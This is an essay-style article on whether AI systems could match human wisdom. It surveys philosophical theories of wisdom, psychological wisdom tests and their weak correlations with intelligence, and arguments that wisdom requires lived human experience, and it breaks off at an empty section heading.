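# Whether machines could match or exceed human wisdom, and when

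## What wisdom, intelligence and a wise machine are

Wisdom is good judgement about how to live and what to do in hard human situations, where goals conflict and no procedure gives the answer. Philosophers have argued about its nature since antiquity. Whether a machine could have it is a newer question, which became practical when people began asking AI systems about their marriages, careers and parents. High scores in mathematics or programming do not answer it, because they may not measure wisdom. The question also combines three questions that have different answers: whether a machine can give wise advice, whether it can be a wise agent, and whether it can live wisely.

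### A decision about care

Suppose Joan's father is 83, lives alone and has fallen twice since the autumn, and she wonders whether to move him into a care home. Part of what she needs is knowledge of how his illness usually develops, what the local homes charge, what inspectors found there, and whether she has the legal right to decide for him. She also needs to reason about the options. If a home costs 5,000 a month and he has 150,000 in savings, the money lasts thirty months. If a night carer would prevent most of the falls at half the price, it lasts sixty, which makes the home a less attractive choice. Joan can get these things wrong, but there are ways to find out if she has.

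The rest is harder. Her father has said for years that he would rather die in his own kitchen. He would be safer in the home but less himself, and safety and independence have no common measure. Joan is exhausted and cannot easily tell whether she is thinking of his good or her own sleep, which probably should count too. Her father's "I'm fine" could be a considered wish or fear. Perhaps she should decide nothing this month and ask him over lunch what exactly he dreads about the home. Joan needs wisdom for this part, but the parts are not fully separate, because she also needs some wisdom to know which facts are worth finding out.

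In *Imagining and building wise machines*, Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) call such problems intractable, meaning that analysis cannot settle them, and list seven possible causes. At least four apply to Joan's problem. The values at stake have no common measure. The choice may change what her father wants, so that after a year in the home he disagrees with what he thought when he moved in. Nobody can list all the possible outcomes, and any probabilities assigned to them would be guesses. His health also keeps changing while she decides.

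### Intelligence

Intelligence is the ability to learn, reason and reach goals across many kinds of task, whatever the goals are. That wording follows Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, who collected psychologists' definitions, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". It has lasted: *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it among the main candidates. Legg and Hutter also turned it into a formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π:

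Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in an environment. K is the length of the shortest computer program that describes the environment, so simpler environments get more weight. The reward represents the goal and comes from outside the agent. An agent that reliably collects it scores well whether the goal is curing a disease or defrauding pensioners, because the sum doesn't measure whether the goal is good.

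Psychologists did not always separate intelligence and wisdom so sharply. Alfred Binet, who developed the first modern intelligence test in 1905, thought the fundamental faculty in intelligence was judgement, which he also called good sense and practical sense. That is close to what most people mean by wisdom, though his test consisted of thirty short tasks such as counting coins and comparing weights. So the two ideas are far apart partly because of how later researchers chose to define intelligence.

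This matters for a recurring argument about AI. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems that optimise for goals, uses "intelligence-completeness thesis" for the view that wisdom is simply what a sufficiently intelligent system already does. The paper rejects this view, arguing that a system of any intelligence could have any final goal, including a catastrophic one. That seems right if one accepts Legg and Hutter's definition. But the argument assumes that wisdom includes good aims. A system with no aims of its own might still tell Joan what a wise friend would tell her, and the definitions don't rule out that more intelligence would be enough for that.

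### Aristotle's two kinds of wisdom and Nozick's list

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle described two kinds of wisdom. Theoretical wisdom (*sophia*) is knowledge of the highest and most unchanging things, together with a grasp of the principles they follow from. Practical wisdom (*phronesis*) is the ability to deliberate well about what makes for a good life as a whole. His examples of people with only theoretical wisdom are the early philosophers Anaxagoras and Thales, who knew things that were remarkable and difficult "but useless", because they did not seek human goods and could not see what was to their own advantage. His example of someone with practical wisdom is the Athenian statesman Pericles.

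Practical wisdom also requires knowledge of particular cases. Someone who knows that light meats are easy to digest, but not which meats are light, will do less for anyone's health than someone who just knows that chicken is good for you. Swartwood (2022), in *Philosophical Foundations for the Study of Wisdom*, gives a modern version of Thales in Glenda, who has mastered physics, chemistry, biology, psychology and mathematics but is casually cruel and has no idea how to handle a quarrel. People who ask whether a machine could be wise nearly always mean practical wisdom, which a system doesn't demonstrate just by knowing all of Glenda's subjects.

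Aristotle used the word "cleverness" for something very like Legg and Hutter's intelligence, meaning the ability to achieve whatever goal one has set. He thought practical wisdom requires cleverness but also requires being good. Some philosophers now dispute the second requirement.

In 1989 the American philosopher Robert Nozick tried to list what a wise person knows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, by Sharon Ryan, quotes his list of about fifteen items. Nozick's wise person knows which goals and values matter most, how to reach them without giving up too much, and what dangers lie on the way. They understand how people differ in their actions and motives, and how hard facts and institutions are to change. They know what nobody can achieve and how to accept it, when a goal has been achieved well enough, when to take the long view, how to improve relationships, and the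 true value of things when it isn't obvious. They can cope with both tragedy and good fortune, and they understand their own real motives.

A well-read person or a language model could write out a decent version of most of this in an afternoon. The hard item is knowing "what is appropriate when", because it means applying all the others to one case.

### Four accounts of what makes a person wise

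Philosophers have offered several theories of wisdom, one of which starts from humility. In Plato's *Apology*, the oracle at Delphi declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. He questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they all claim to know more than they do. The craftsmen do know their crafts, but they think this qualifies them to speak on much else. On one reading of the story, a person is wise to the extent that they believe they are not wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) objects that many people firmly believe they are not wise and are correct. Humility is still one ingredient of wisdom, and Confucian and Daoist texts also give it a place, but it cannot be the whole. This matters for machines because a developer can easily make a program end every answer with an admission that it may be wrong.

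A second family of theories treats wisdom as knowledge of how to live well. Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom in Theology*, divides that knowledge into three parts: what is good or important for well-being, where one stands in relation to it, and a strategy for getting it. He supports each part with an example of someone who lacks it. If two sisters have nursed a grudge for years and only one comes to see that peace in the family matters more than her pride, the other is less wise. Someone who rightly values friendship but has not noticed that his selfishness is driving his friends away seems foolish. A supposed sage who knows that he needs tranquillity but has no idea how to find it is not very wise. Grimm also distinguishes being wise in general from being a wise mechanic, who may know everything about your car but be an indifferent father.

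Philosophers within this family of views disagree about what a wise person must know or understand. Shane Ryan (a different philosopher from Sharon Ryan) prefers understanding to knowledge, partly because someone who has merely been told how to live well could not help others with their predicaments, as people expect the wise to do. Dennis Whitcomb holds that if two people are equally good at living, the one who knows more of a valuable academic subject is wiser. Shane Ryan does not think that knowing a little more chemistry makes a person wiser. If Whitcomb is right, language models start with a large lead on one component of wisdom, but on Shane Ryan's view that lead matters little except where the learning helps somebody to live well.

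Sharon Ryan's own theory replaces knowledge with rational belief, because knowledge has to be true and much of what Socrates, Confucius and Hypatia believed about the world has turned out to be false. A theory that required knowledge would exclude nearly everyone from the distant past. In her *Wisdom* entry she sets four conditions. A wise person has justified beliefs on a wide range of academic subjects, and justified beliefs about how to live rationally, which for her includes living morally. They are committed to living that way. They also have very few unjustified beliefs and are sensitive to their own limits. A machine might meet most of these conditions by having good beliefs, if it has beliefs at all, but it would also have to be committed to a way of living.

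The remaining account treats wisdom as an expert skill, like a firefighter's or a chess player's. In *Wisdom*, Tsai argues for this in two steps. The first is that being wise means knowing how to live well, and the second is that knowing how to live well means having expertise in it. Tsai treats the first step as a stipulation about what the word means, so the argument depends on the second. In a version Tsai reconstructs from Swartwood's earlier work, the skill has five parts: intuition, deliberation, metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking), self-regulation and self-cultivation.

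Tsai considers two objections to this account. The first is that an expert usually takes the end of the skill as given, as a chess player does not ask whether to try for checkmate, whereas a wise person has to ask which ends are worth pursuing. Tsai replies that experts can and should deliberate about ends too. The second is that wisdom is harder to learn from feedback than other skills are. A firefighter who sprays the wrong spot sees the roof collapse, but if Joan moves her father and he dies the next winter, she learns very little about whether she chose well. Swartwood, who favours the skill account, accepts that observation alone cannot supply the needed feedback and thinks that careful reflection has to make up for it. This second objection seems more serious for anyone who hopes to train a machine in wisdom, because training depends on feedback.

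### Three senses of a wise machine

The machines at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such a model is a neural network, which uses a huge set of adjustable numbers to assign a probability to each word fragment that might come next in a text. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text, including books, websites and computer code. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably answer questions. The developers therefore train it further on example conversations, ratings in which people or other models pick the better of two answers, and tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result and reward success. To produce an answer, the model chooses one fragment, adds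 it to the text and repeats the process. Developers also connect models to search engines, files and other software so that they can carry out long tasks as well as hold conversations.

Nobody writes down rules for wise conduct in this process, which weakens one traditional reason to doubt that machines could be wise. According to Swartwood, many philosophers think that no set of principles could capture what a wise person grasps in a form that an unwise person could apply. They may well be right, but a network that has learned from examples is not a set of principles, so the argument does not apply to it without further steps.

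A machine gives *wise advice* when the content of its advice is as good as a wise person's, regardless of how the advice is produced. To meet this standard, it would have to give people in Joan's position advice that fits their case and holds up later, as often as a wise person would. It would have to do so across many kinds of trouble, including the common kind where the person asking has told the story in their own favour. Success is hard to score because, as Swartwood observes, no test of a good decision about how to live is as clear as the result of a chess game. In his view, psychologists' measures of wisdom have not supplied such a test.

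A *wise agent* reliably judges and acts well for good reasons of its own. Suppose Joan gives a machine control of her father's budget and his carers' rota. It succeeds if it acts well over months in which nobody asks it anything. For example, it notices that her father has stopped eating, does not cancel visits to meet a spending target, and consults Joan when the decision is properly hers. Aristotle made a similar distinction when he wrote that understanding "only judges" whereas practical wisdom "issues commands". He also held that someone who reaches the right act through a false premise has not deliberated excellently. A false premise may do no harm in a single piece of advice, but in an agent it will eventually lead to a wrong act. Tests of ability are therefore poor evidence about agents. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper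 on artificial general intelligence, distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do.

*Living wisely* means conducting one's own life well in the light of what one understands. Good advisers can fail at this. Swartwood imagines a person with "advice-guru-wisdom", whose sayings inspire others but who blunders through every situation of his own. A machine could succeed or fail at living wisely only if it had a life that could go well or badly for it. Grimm holds that wise people know where they stand in relation to their own well-being, a condition with no obvious meaning for a system that has no well-being. Aristotle thought that what is good differs between people and fish, and he reported that people credit even some animals with practical wisdom, those that show foresight about their own lives. On that view, a machine with interests of its own might live wisely by standards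 unlike human ones.

### The human comparison

The claim that a machine matches or exceeds human wisdom means different things depending on which people it is compared with. Legg and Hutter point out that even an IQ score only places a person relative to some larger group. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023), a set of guidelines for testing AI systems with psychologists' methods, urges researchers to specify which human population serves as the reference.

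*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for artificial general intelligence at one well-educated adult and expressly excludes the combined skills of all such adults. Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and reporting the percentage it outperforms. Both papers divide general intelligence into ten abilities. The DeepMind list includes metacognition and social cognition, which are close to parts of wisdom, but neither list includes judging which goals are worth having, so a system could meet either standard without being tested on this.

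There are at least four candidates for the human standard of wisdom. The average adult is the easiest to beat and the least interesting, since Joan would be unlikely to ask a random stranger for advice about her father. A trained counsellor, such as a social worker who has seen several hundred families through the same decision, is a more useful standard for advice, because that is roughly the person the machine would assist or replace. People whom others name as wise are closer to what the word means, but they are few, and those who name them may be rewarding eloquence, which language models already have.

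The last candidate is a good institution, such as a hospital ethics committee or a well-run court, which has several people, a record of earlier cases and some way to appeal. Johnson and colleagues note that people hand over much of their thinking to the social world around them, including institutions that produce knowledge. An institution is the fair comparison for a machine that will make decisions affecting many people. Such a machine could be wiser than any one member of a committee and still be a poor substitute for the committee.

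The conditions matter as well as the group. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and tools. That is reasonable for a memory test, but people seldom settle a question like Joan's alone and in one sitting. A counsellor with ten minutes and no notes is much easier for a machine to match than the same counsellor with a week, the father's file and a colleague to telephone.

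## How psychologists measure wisdom and how it relates to intelligence

Psychologists have been trying since the 1980s to develop a way to score people's wisdom, which philosophers' accounts lack. These scores make it possible to check whether wiser people are also more intelligent. The field is young and not very unified. Dong, Weststrate and Fournier (2023), in *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*, found fewer than ten journal articles a decade with wisdom as a keyword before 1980 and 720 from 2010 on, and they remark that there have been almost as many definitions as research teams. Still, most measures are either performance tests, in which raters judge people's responses to a hard problem, or questionnaires, in which people describe themselves.

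### The Berlin model

Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin devised the best-known performance test. *Wisdom* (Baltes and Staudinger, 2000) defines wisdom as expert knowledge about the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning how to plan, manage and understand a good life. An interviewer presents a short dilemma about an invented person, and the participant thinks aloud about what one could consider and do. In one dilemma, a friend telephones to say he has decided to kill himself. In another, a fifteen-year-old girl wants to get married right away. A third concerns people who look back over their lives and realise they have not achieved what they once planned.

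The researchers record and transcribe the answer. According to Judith Glück's textbook chapter *Wisdom*, ten trained raters then mark it, two for each of five criteria. They give marks from 1 to 7 for how closely it resembles an ideal answer, and the average is the person's wisdom score. Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, published idealised answers to the third dilemma, which show what the raters are looking for:

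| Criterion | What a strong answer to the third dilemma contains |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge about life | Old people often look back to find a pattern in their story, and younger people have other reasons |
| Procedural knowledge | The person could look for what they did achieve, and ask why some things failed, since losses often bring benefits |
| Lifespan contextualism | A great deal depends on the person's age and on what they can still change |
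| Value relativism | A goal that one person thinks vital may mean nothing to another, and neither has to be wrong |
| Recognising and managing uncertainty | The speaker admits to not knowing how any of this would work out in a real case |

Suppose someone says only that such a person should stop dwelling on the past and find a new goal. That is a basic strategy, so it might score 2 for procedural knowledge, but it would probably score 1 on the other four criteria, for an average of 1.2. Someone who made all five points in the table and developed them might get fives and sixes. These scores are illustrative, but real ones are lower than one might expect. Baltes and Staudinger call an answer wise only if it scores above about 5 on every criterion. In two of their studies, clinical psychologists, who deal with such problems for a living, averaged 3.8.

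The test has an obvious weakness, which is that four of the five criteria reward noticing the considerations and only procedural knowledge bears directly on what to do about them. Someone could score well by discussing Joan's father's generation, his fear of the home, her exhaustion and the unpredictability of old age without helping her decide. Glück and colleagues raise a related worry, that people may give what they think is a good response rather than what they actually think. Any speaker or system that is good at producing balanced paragraphs will have an advantage on the test.

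### Balance theory, Ardelt's scale and the common model

Robert Sternberg's balance theory defines wisdom as the use of practical intelligence, creativity and knowledge, guided by values, to reach a common good. Wise people balance their own interests, other people's and those of larger bodies such as a community. They do so by adapting to their circumstances, reshaping them or choosing different ones. Joan would have to weigh her own health and job, her father's wishes and perhaps her brother's, and the claims of other families waiting for the same place in the home. She could adapt by visiting more often, reshape the situation by installing a stairlift and arranging a night carer, or choose a new one by moving him. Because the theory requires aiming at a common good, someone who skilfully played the interests off against each other purely for private gain would not count as wise. Baltes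 and Staudinger saw much similarity between this theory and their own, though in 2000 they described Sternberg's as largely theoretical.

Monika Ardelt objects to treating wisdom as knowledge. The Berlin group sees wisdom as a body of knowledge that can exist outside any individual, in a book or a proverb, but Ardelt thinks it exists only in people whom experience has changed. Her Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale therefore measures personal qualities. People rate on a five-point scale how far they agree with each of 39 statements or how well it describes them. Fourteen statements cover the desire to understand life deeply, twelve cover reflection, meaning the willingness to look at things and oneself from several sides, and thirteen cover compassion for others. A wise person should disagree with many of the statements, such as "Ignorance is bliss" or the claim that things often go wrong through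 no fault of one's own.

Ardelt reversed items partly because people may misjudge their own wisdom. Wise people know their limits and may rate themselves low, while foolish people may not notice theirs. The reversals have not wholly solved the problem, since Dong and colleagues found that scores on Ardelt's scale correlate at .27 with measures of the tendency to present oneself favourably. The problem is worse with a language model, because its agreement that it feels compassion for everyone would be evidence of very little beyond what text it produces.

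In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers met to find common ground, and Igor Grossmann and colleagues published the resulting model in 2020. It describes wisdom as metacognition with moral grounding. The metacognitive part includes considering several perspectives, integrating opposed views, fitting the solution to the situation and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. The moral part includes balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing the truth and recognising a shared humanity with people outside one's own group. Johnson and colleagues similarly propose that wise AI depends on metacognition.

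Grossmann also has a performance test that fits this model fairly well. Participants read about a conflict, for example in a newspaper article or a letter to an advice column, and predict how it will unfold and why. Raters score six features of the reasoning, including whether the person takes the different parties' perspectives, expects change and looks for compromise. Researchers still disagree despite the common model. Grossmann (2024), in an encyclopedia entry also called *Wisdom*, says it is unsettled whether empathy is part of wisdom or separate from it, and even whether wisdom belongs to individuals or emerges from people together with their surroundings.

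### Correlations with intelligence

Psychologists measure how two scores are related with a correlation coefficient, r, which ranges from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the scores have no linear relation. Squaring r gives the share of the variation in one score that the other statistically accounts for. Dong and colleagues treat an r of .10 as small, .20 as medium and .30 as large in this area of psychology.

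In the most detailed single study, *The Psychometric Location of Wisdom-Related Performance*, Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes (1997) gave 125 people from the Berlin area three Berlin dilemmas and 33 scales of intelligence, personality and thinking style. The participants were aged 19 to 87 and had very varied occupations. Wisdom scores correlated at .29 with a test of abstract reasoning, in which people complete patterns, and at .34 with vocabulary. The correlation with openness to experience, a personality trait, was higher at .42. People who scored well on creativity also tended to do better on the dilemmas (.37), and people who described their thinking style as conservative tended to do worse (−.36).

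The study's best-known result is that intelligence uniquely explained only 2% of the variation in wisdom scores. That figure is easy to misread. Ten selected measures together explained 40%, and intelligence had a part in more of this than its unique share suggests:

intelligence = 2% alone + 2% shared with personality + 2% shared with thinking style and creativity + 9% shared with both = 15%

Intelligence goes along with wisdom to some extent, but mostly in people who are also open, creative and inclined to weigh things up. The statistics don't show which of these traits is responsible. If intelligence helps make people creative, and creativity helps them with life's dilemmas, this method doesn't count their shared contribution towards either. The 2% is therefore a poor estimate of how much wisdom would fall if intelligence did.

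Dong and colleagues statistically combined the results of the available studies in a meta-analysis. They had 17 samples for intelligence, 98 for age and 38 for openness. In the table, "ns" marks a correlation that they could not distinguish from zero.

| Wisdom measure | Intelligence | Age | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All measures | .12 | .04 | .29 |
| Performance tests | .15 | .05 (ns) | .18 |
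| Questionnaires | .03 (ns) | .04 | .34 |
| Berlin test | .22 | −.02 (ns) | .21 |
| Grossmann's test | .05 (ns) | .11 | .04 (ns) |
| Ardelt's scale | .08 (ns) | .05 | .33 |

Wisdom has a small correlation with intelligence when measured by performance tests and almost none when measured by questionnaires. Dong and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that a hard dilemma calls for a person's best thinking, whereas a questionnaire asks about their usual habits. Glück and Weststrate (2022), in *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, offer a similar explanation, that measures focused on the cognitive parts of wisdom correlate more with other cognitive abilities.

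Neither explanation quite fits Grossmann's test, in which raters also judge people's reasoning but scores are barely related to intelligence. The Berlin test may differ because it gives marks for knowledge. Across all the measures, wisdom correlated at .21 with crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary) and at only .07 with fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems). If the marks for knowledge explain the difference, the Berlin test's correlation with intelligence partly reflects how much people know and how well they express it.

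Glück and colleagues found a weaker relationship. They gave one Berlin dilemma to 94 Austrians, and wisdom scores correlated at .10 with reasoning and .13 with vocabulary, neither distinguishable from zero. A sample that small could easily produce these figures even if the true correlation were .22, so the study is only weak evidence against the pooled estimate.

How far should one trust the low numbers? Measurement error is one reason for caution, because it shrinks any correlation:

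observed r = true r × √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of a score's variation that is not random error. If the Berlin test had a reliability of .7 and the intelligence test .8, an observed correlation of .22 would imply a true correlation of about .29, which is still far too low for the two to be the same thing.

The other reason, which I think is more serious, is that the wisdom tests correlate only weakly with one another. In the Austrian study, the Berlin test correlated at .25 with Ardelt's scale, hardly more than its .22 correlation with intelligence in the meta-analysis. If a correlation that low shows that wisdom is distinct from intelligence, it also shows that the two wisdom tests measure different things. It is safer to conclude that several different things are called wisdom, and that none of those measured so far is close to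 intelligence.

Jeste, Graham and colleagues (2020) report in *Beyond artificial intelligence* that people can lose wisdom without a fall in IQ after damage to certain frontal and emotional regions of the brain. One of their examples is Phineas Gage, the American railway foreman who survived an iron rod through the head in 1848, but nobody can know what happened to his IQ because Binet's test came more than fifty years later. Their stronger example is one form of frontotemporal dementia, in which patients may keep their test scores while their judgement and concern for others deteriorate. Such cases suggest that wise conduct depends on something that intelligence tests miss, but they don't show that a person could stay wise after losing intelligence.

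### Age and personality

The popular idea that people grow wiser with age has little support. The pooled correlation between age and wisdom was .04, and in samples of people over about 60 it was −.11. Baltes and Staudinger combined four studies of 533 people aged 20 to 89 and found no trend between about 25 and 75. Jeste and colleagues write that wisdom can increase with age until the eighties, which may be true of some people or some components, but the averages are flat. The studies compared people of different ages at one time instead of following the same people over time, so differences between generations could hide a real change. On this evidence, decades of living do not seem to be enough to raise the score, and whether they are necessary is a separate question.

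Openness is the only one of the five standard personality traits that correlates with wisdom on both questionnaires and performance tests. Wisdom also correlates with agreeableness (.28) and neuroticism (−.30) on questionnaires, but not on performance tests. Some of the difference probably arises because people describe themselves in the same flattering or unflattering way on the wisdom and personality questionnaires. Most of the research took place in rich Western countries, as Dong and colleagues point out, so all these figures mainly describe Westerners.

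### Other people's problems

People seem to reason better about other people's lives than about their own. According to Glück's chapter, Ursula Staudinger thinks some people are quite wise about others' problems but have great difficulty with their own. Staudinger and a colleague designed a separate test for wisdom about oneself, the Bremen paradigm, in which people describe how they behave as a friend, why they behave that way and what they would like to change.

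Grossmann and Ethan Kross tested the gap experimentally in 2014. They asked people in long-term relationships to imagine that either their own partner or a close friend's partner had been unfaithful, and to think about how things might develop. People were randomly assigned to one version, so the two groups should not have differed in wisdom beforehand. Those thinking about the friend were more ready to recognise the limits of their knowledge, consider other people's perspectives and look for a compromise. The gap appeared in both older and younger adults. It closed when people thought about their own case from a distance, as if it were happening to someone else. The researchers named it Solomon's paradox, after the biblical king who was famous for his counsel but managed his own affairs badly. An imagined betrayal is a narrow basis for a general law, but the finding matches what most people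 will have noticed about their friends.

This complicates any human standard for machines. A machine that advises Joan is, like the friend, outside the problem. If researchers compare its advice with what Joan works out alone, part of any advantage will come from that distance. A fairer comparison is with a sensible person who has no stake in the matter, or with Joan after she has tried to see the problem as an outsider would.

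People also score higher when they consult others, even in imagination. Baltes and Staudinger describe an experiment in which some people discussed a dilemma with someone they knew before answering it alone, and others held an imaginary conversation with a person of their choice. When people also had time to reflect afterwards, both methods raised scores by almost one standard deviation, a common unit for the spread of scores. Glück and colleagues recruited 47 people whom acquaintances had nominated as wise. The nominees averaged 3.17 on the Berlin test, against 2.62 for a matched group, a gap of about half a standard deviation. The comparison is rough because the studies used different dilemmas, but it suggests that talking a problem over can raise scores by more than the gap between people nominated as wise and similar people who weren't.

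### Swartwood's objection

All this assumes that the tests measure wisdom, which Swartwood doubts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that wisdom is a normative ideal, so empirical research alone cannot give an adequate account of it. A normative ideal concerns how people ought to judge, and surveys can show what people admire but not whether they are right to admire it. If everyone in a town regarded obedience to one's parents as the height of wisdom, they would nominate as wise the people who tell Joan to do whatever her father wants, and a test built to match those nominations would give those people high scores.

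*The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life* offers a general reply to concerns like Swartwood's. It argues that researchers can test a model of wisdom to some extent by its predictions. For example, if scores on a measure fell steadily through old age, researchers would have reason to suspect the measure. The paper concedes that this is partly circular, because researchers' expectations come from the same popular ideas and theories as the tests do.

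The Berlin group sought judgements of wisdom from outside psychology. A panel of non-psychologists considered 156 public figures and chose 21 as wise, none of them psychologists. These 21 did at least as well on the Berlin dilemmas as clinical psychologists of similar age. Staudinger and colleagues also cite a correlation of .79 between the trained raters' scores and the judgements of ordinary readers. The Austrian nominees are weaker evidence, because their lead on the Berlin test became only marginally significant once Glück and colleagues controlled for education and vocabulary.

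I think these replies establish less than psychologists need. They show that the test identifies answers and people that the public considers wise, which Swartwood says is not enough. Baltes and Staudinger accept that wisdom is more than any one method can capture. The tests are still useful, because most philosophers agree that a wise person recognises the limits of their knowledge and takes other people's perspectives seriously, and psychologists can test whether someone does. A very low score is therefore decent evidence that someone lacks part of what makes a person wise, but a high score is weaker evidence that they would judge well when it mattered.

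### From people to machines

Even among humans, who are built alike and live broadly similar lives, intelligence is only weakly correlated with wisdom. Someone's intelligence is therefore a poor guide to how well they will handle a hard decision about life, and it would be rash to assume that it is a better guide for a machine.

These studies don't show that intelligence contributes little to wisdom, because everyone in them could follow the dilemma, hold a conversation and remember what they had said a minute earlier. Similarly, eyesight may do little to predict accidents among licensed drivers, because people who cannot see don't pass the driving test. Staudinger and colleagues suggest that intelligence is necessary for wisdom but not sufficient. If so, AI advice may have improved a great deal as programs that could barely keep to a subject gave way to models that can reason through a family's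 finances, even if a further gain in intelligence of the same size would add little. The human studies provide no evidence about systems far above the human range, because they include no such cases.

Correlations found in humans need not hold in machines. They describe how differences between people go together, and those differences have causes such as genes, schooling, health and upbringing. Machines get their abilities in other ways and can combine them in ways that no person does. In 1997 the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, but it could not hold a conversation, as every human grandmaster can. A language model has read more than anyone alive, and acquired knowledge is the part of intelligence most closely correlated with wisdom scores in people, so this should help it, particularly on the Berlin test. But it has had no childhood or marriage, and it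 has no obvious counterpart to the motives that make an open-minded person curious about other people's lives.

To learn how intelligence and wisdom are related in machines, researchers would have to score many systems on both. They might well find a strong correlation, but it would not show that intelligence produces wisdom, because developers tend to improve everything at once. A newer model usually has more data, more computation and more training in giving advice than the one before. A better experiment would change one thing at a time, for instance by training a model further on mathematics alone and checking whether its advice to people like Joan improved.

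## Whether wisdom requires having lived a human life

Age barely correlates with wisdom scores, so living for a long time does not seem to make people wise. Living could still be necessary, because everyone who took those tests had lived some human life. Many critics of AI think it is necessary, and conclude that machines cannot be wise. Their reasoning usually has this form:

1. Judging well about human lives requires understanding what matters in them.
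2. That understanding comes only from living a human life.
3. No machine lives a human life.
4. So no machine can judge well about human lives.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. To judge new cases well, an adviser seems to need understanding, or at least something that does the same job. A phrase book contains correct French without understanding any of it, but it is useless for any sentence it leaves out. Most of the dispute is therefore about the claim that understanding comes only from living (the experience premise). People defend this premise for different reasons, and a machine might overcome some of them but not others.

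### Years and particular cases

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observes that young people become good at geometry and mathematics, but that nobody expects them to have practical wisdom. He explains that practical wisdom requires knowing particular cases, which people learn through experience, and the young have not had time to gain much experience. Mathematics deals with abstractions, which a clever child can grasp. On subjects that depend on experience, he adds, the young have no conviction and "merely use the proper language", which is almost the same complaint that critics make about language models.

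Without experience, Joan may be like the person who cannot tell which meats are light. She may know that old people often hide their falls but still miss that her father is hiding his. Aristotle compares experience to eyesight and recommends taking the unproven opinions of older, experienced people as seriously as proofs.

This version of the argument leaves some room for wise machines. Time matters here because people encounter cases slowly, and a machine might get through them faster. Aristotle also lists both teaching and experience as sources of practical wisdom, though the Jubilee Centre (2023), a British research centre on character, complains that he never explains what kind of teaching or experience he means.

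In *Practical Wisdom*, the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse (2006) asked what kind of experience people need to become wise. She concluded that much of what they learn from it is "just plain worldly knowledge", which some wicked people also have, though the wise have a better version. For example, a funeral director who overcharges widows may know a lot about how grieving people behave. People often write this kind of knowledge down, so a language model can learn much of it by reading.

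Hursthouse also stresses a skill that is harder to write down. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she credits the wise with noticing that a person who is smiling is actually hurt, or that someone who seems shifty is only embarrassed. A model that receives a typed summary from Joan cannot see her father's face when he tells her he is fine. A machine with a camera might, so part of the obstacle is missing input rather than not having lived a human life. But the same difficulty affects everything the model has read, because whoever wrote each account had already decided what was worth mentioning, and deciding that is a large part of the skill.

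### Skill, bodies and emotion

The brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an applied mathematician and a philosopher at Berkeley, based their version on how people acquire skills. In their original report, *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition*, they argued that learners depend less on abstract principles and more on concrete experience as they improve. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, illustrates the stages with driving:

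| Stage | What the driver does |
|---|---|
| Novice | Changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number |
| Advanced beginner | Also listens to the engine, and changes up when it sounds as if it is racing |
| Competent | Leaving a motorway, chooses to attend to speed and ignore the gears, works out whether to brake, and feels relieved or shaken afterwards |
| Proficient | Feels at once that the car is going too fast, then decides what to do about it |
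| Expert | Eases off and brakes by the right amount without comparing alternatives |

Hubert Dreyfus thinks learners need emotion to move beyond competence. Competent learners notice more than they can handle, so they have to choose what to treat as important, and they feel responsible for the choice. Dreyfus thinks the resulting elation and remorse strengthen the ways of seeing that worked and weaken the others, until the learner no longer needs rules. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, who stopped improving if they stayed emotionally detached. He concluded that only "emotional, involved, embodied human beings" can become experts. The essay *From Novice to Expert* quotes this from his argument that distance learning could not replace the presence of a teacher.

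The research on nurses shows how people learn, but it doesn't rule out other ways of learning. If emotion matters because it strengthens what worked and weakens what failed, then training a neural network does something similar, since an algorithm adjusts the network's weights after each success or failure. This adjustment doesn't require the network to feel remorse.

Chess is one of Dreyfus's main examples, and it causes the most trouble for his argument. He describes an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one a second. Kaplan still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master, which is good evidence that experts can play well without much conscious calculation. Yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov without a human body or remorse. Dreyfus grants that chess programs reach their goals, and repeats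 the philosopher John Haugeland's remark that they "do not give a damn" about winning. So in chess, at least, humans become good through emotional involvement, but good play doesn't require it. One could fairly reply that chess has fixed rules and a clear result, unlike caring for an old man, but then the obstacle for machines is a lack of clear feedback rather than the lack of a body.

The model also fits hard decisions less well than it fits driving. Experts in Dreyfus's sense do not normally think about what to do, but Rousse and Dreyfus (2021) limit this claim to "when things are proceeding normally", and Dreyfus accepts that an expert in an unfamiliar situation reasons about it. Joan's situation is unfamiliar to her, since most people move a parent into a home only once or twice in their lives. *Knowing more than we can tell*, a paper on virtue and practical skill, criticises Dreyfus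 for leaving too little room for the intellect in ethical conduct, though it also rejects the opposite extreme.

### Having something at stake

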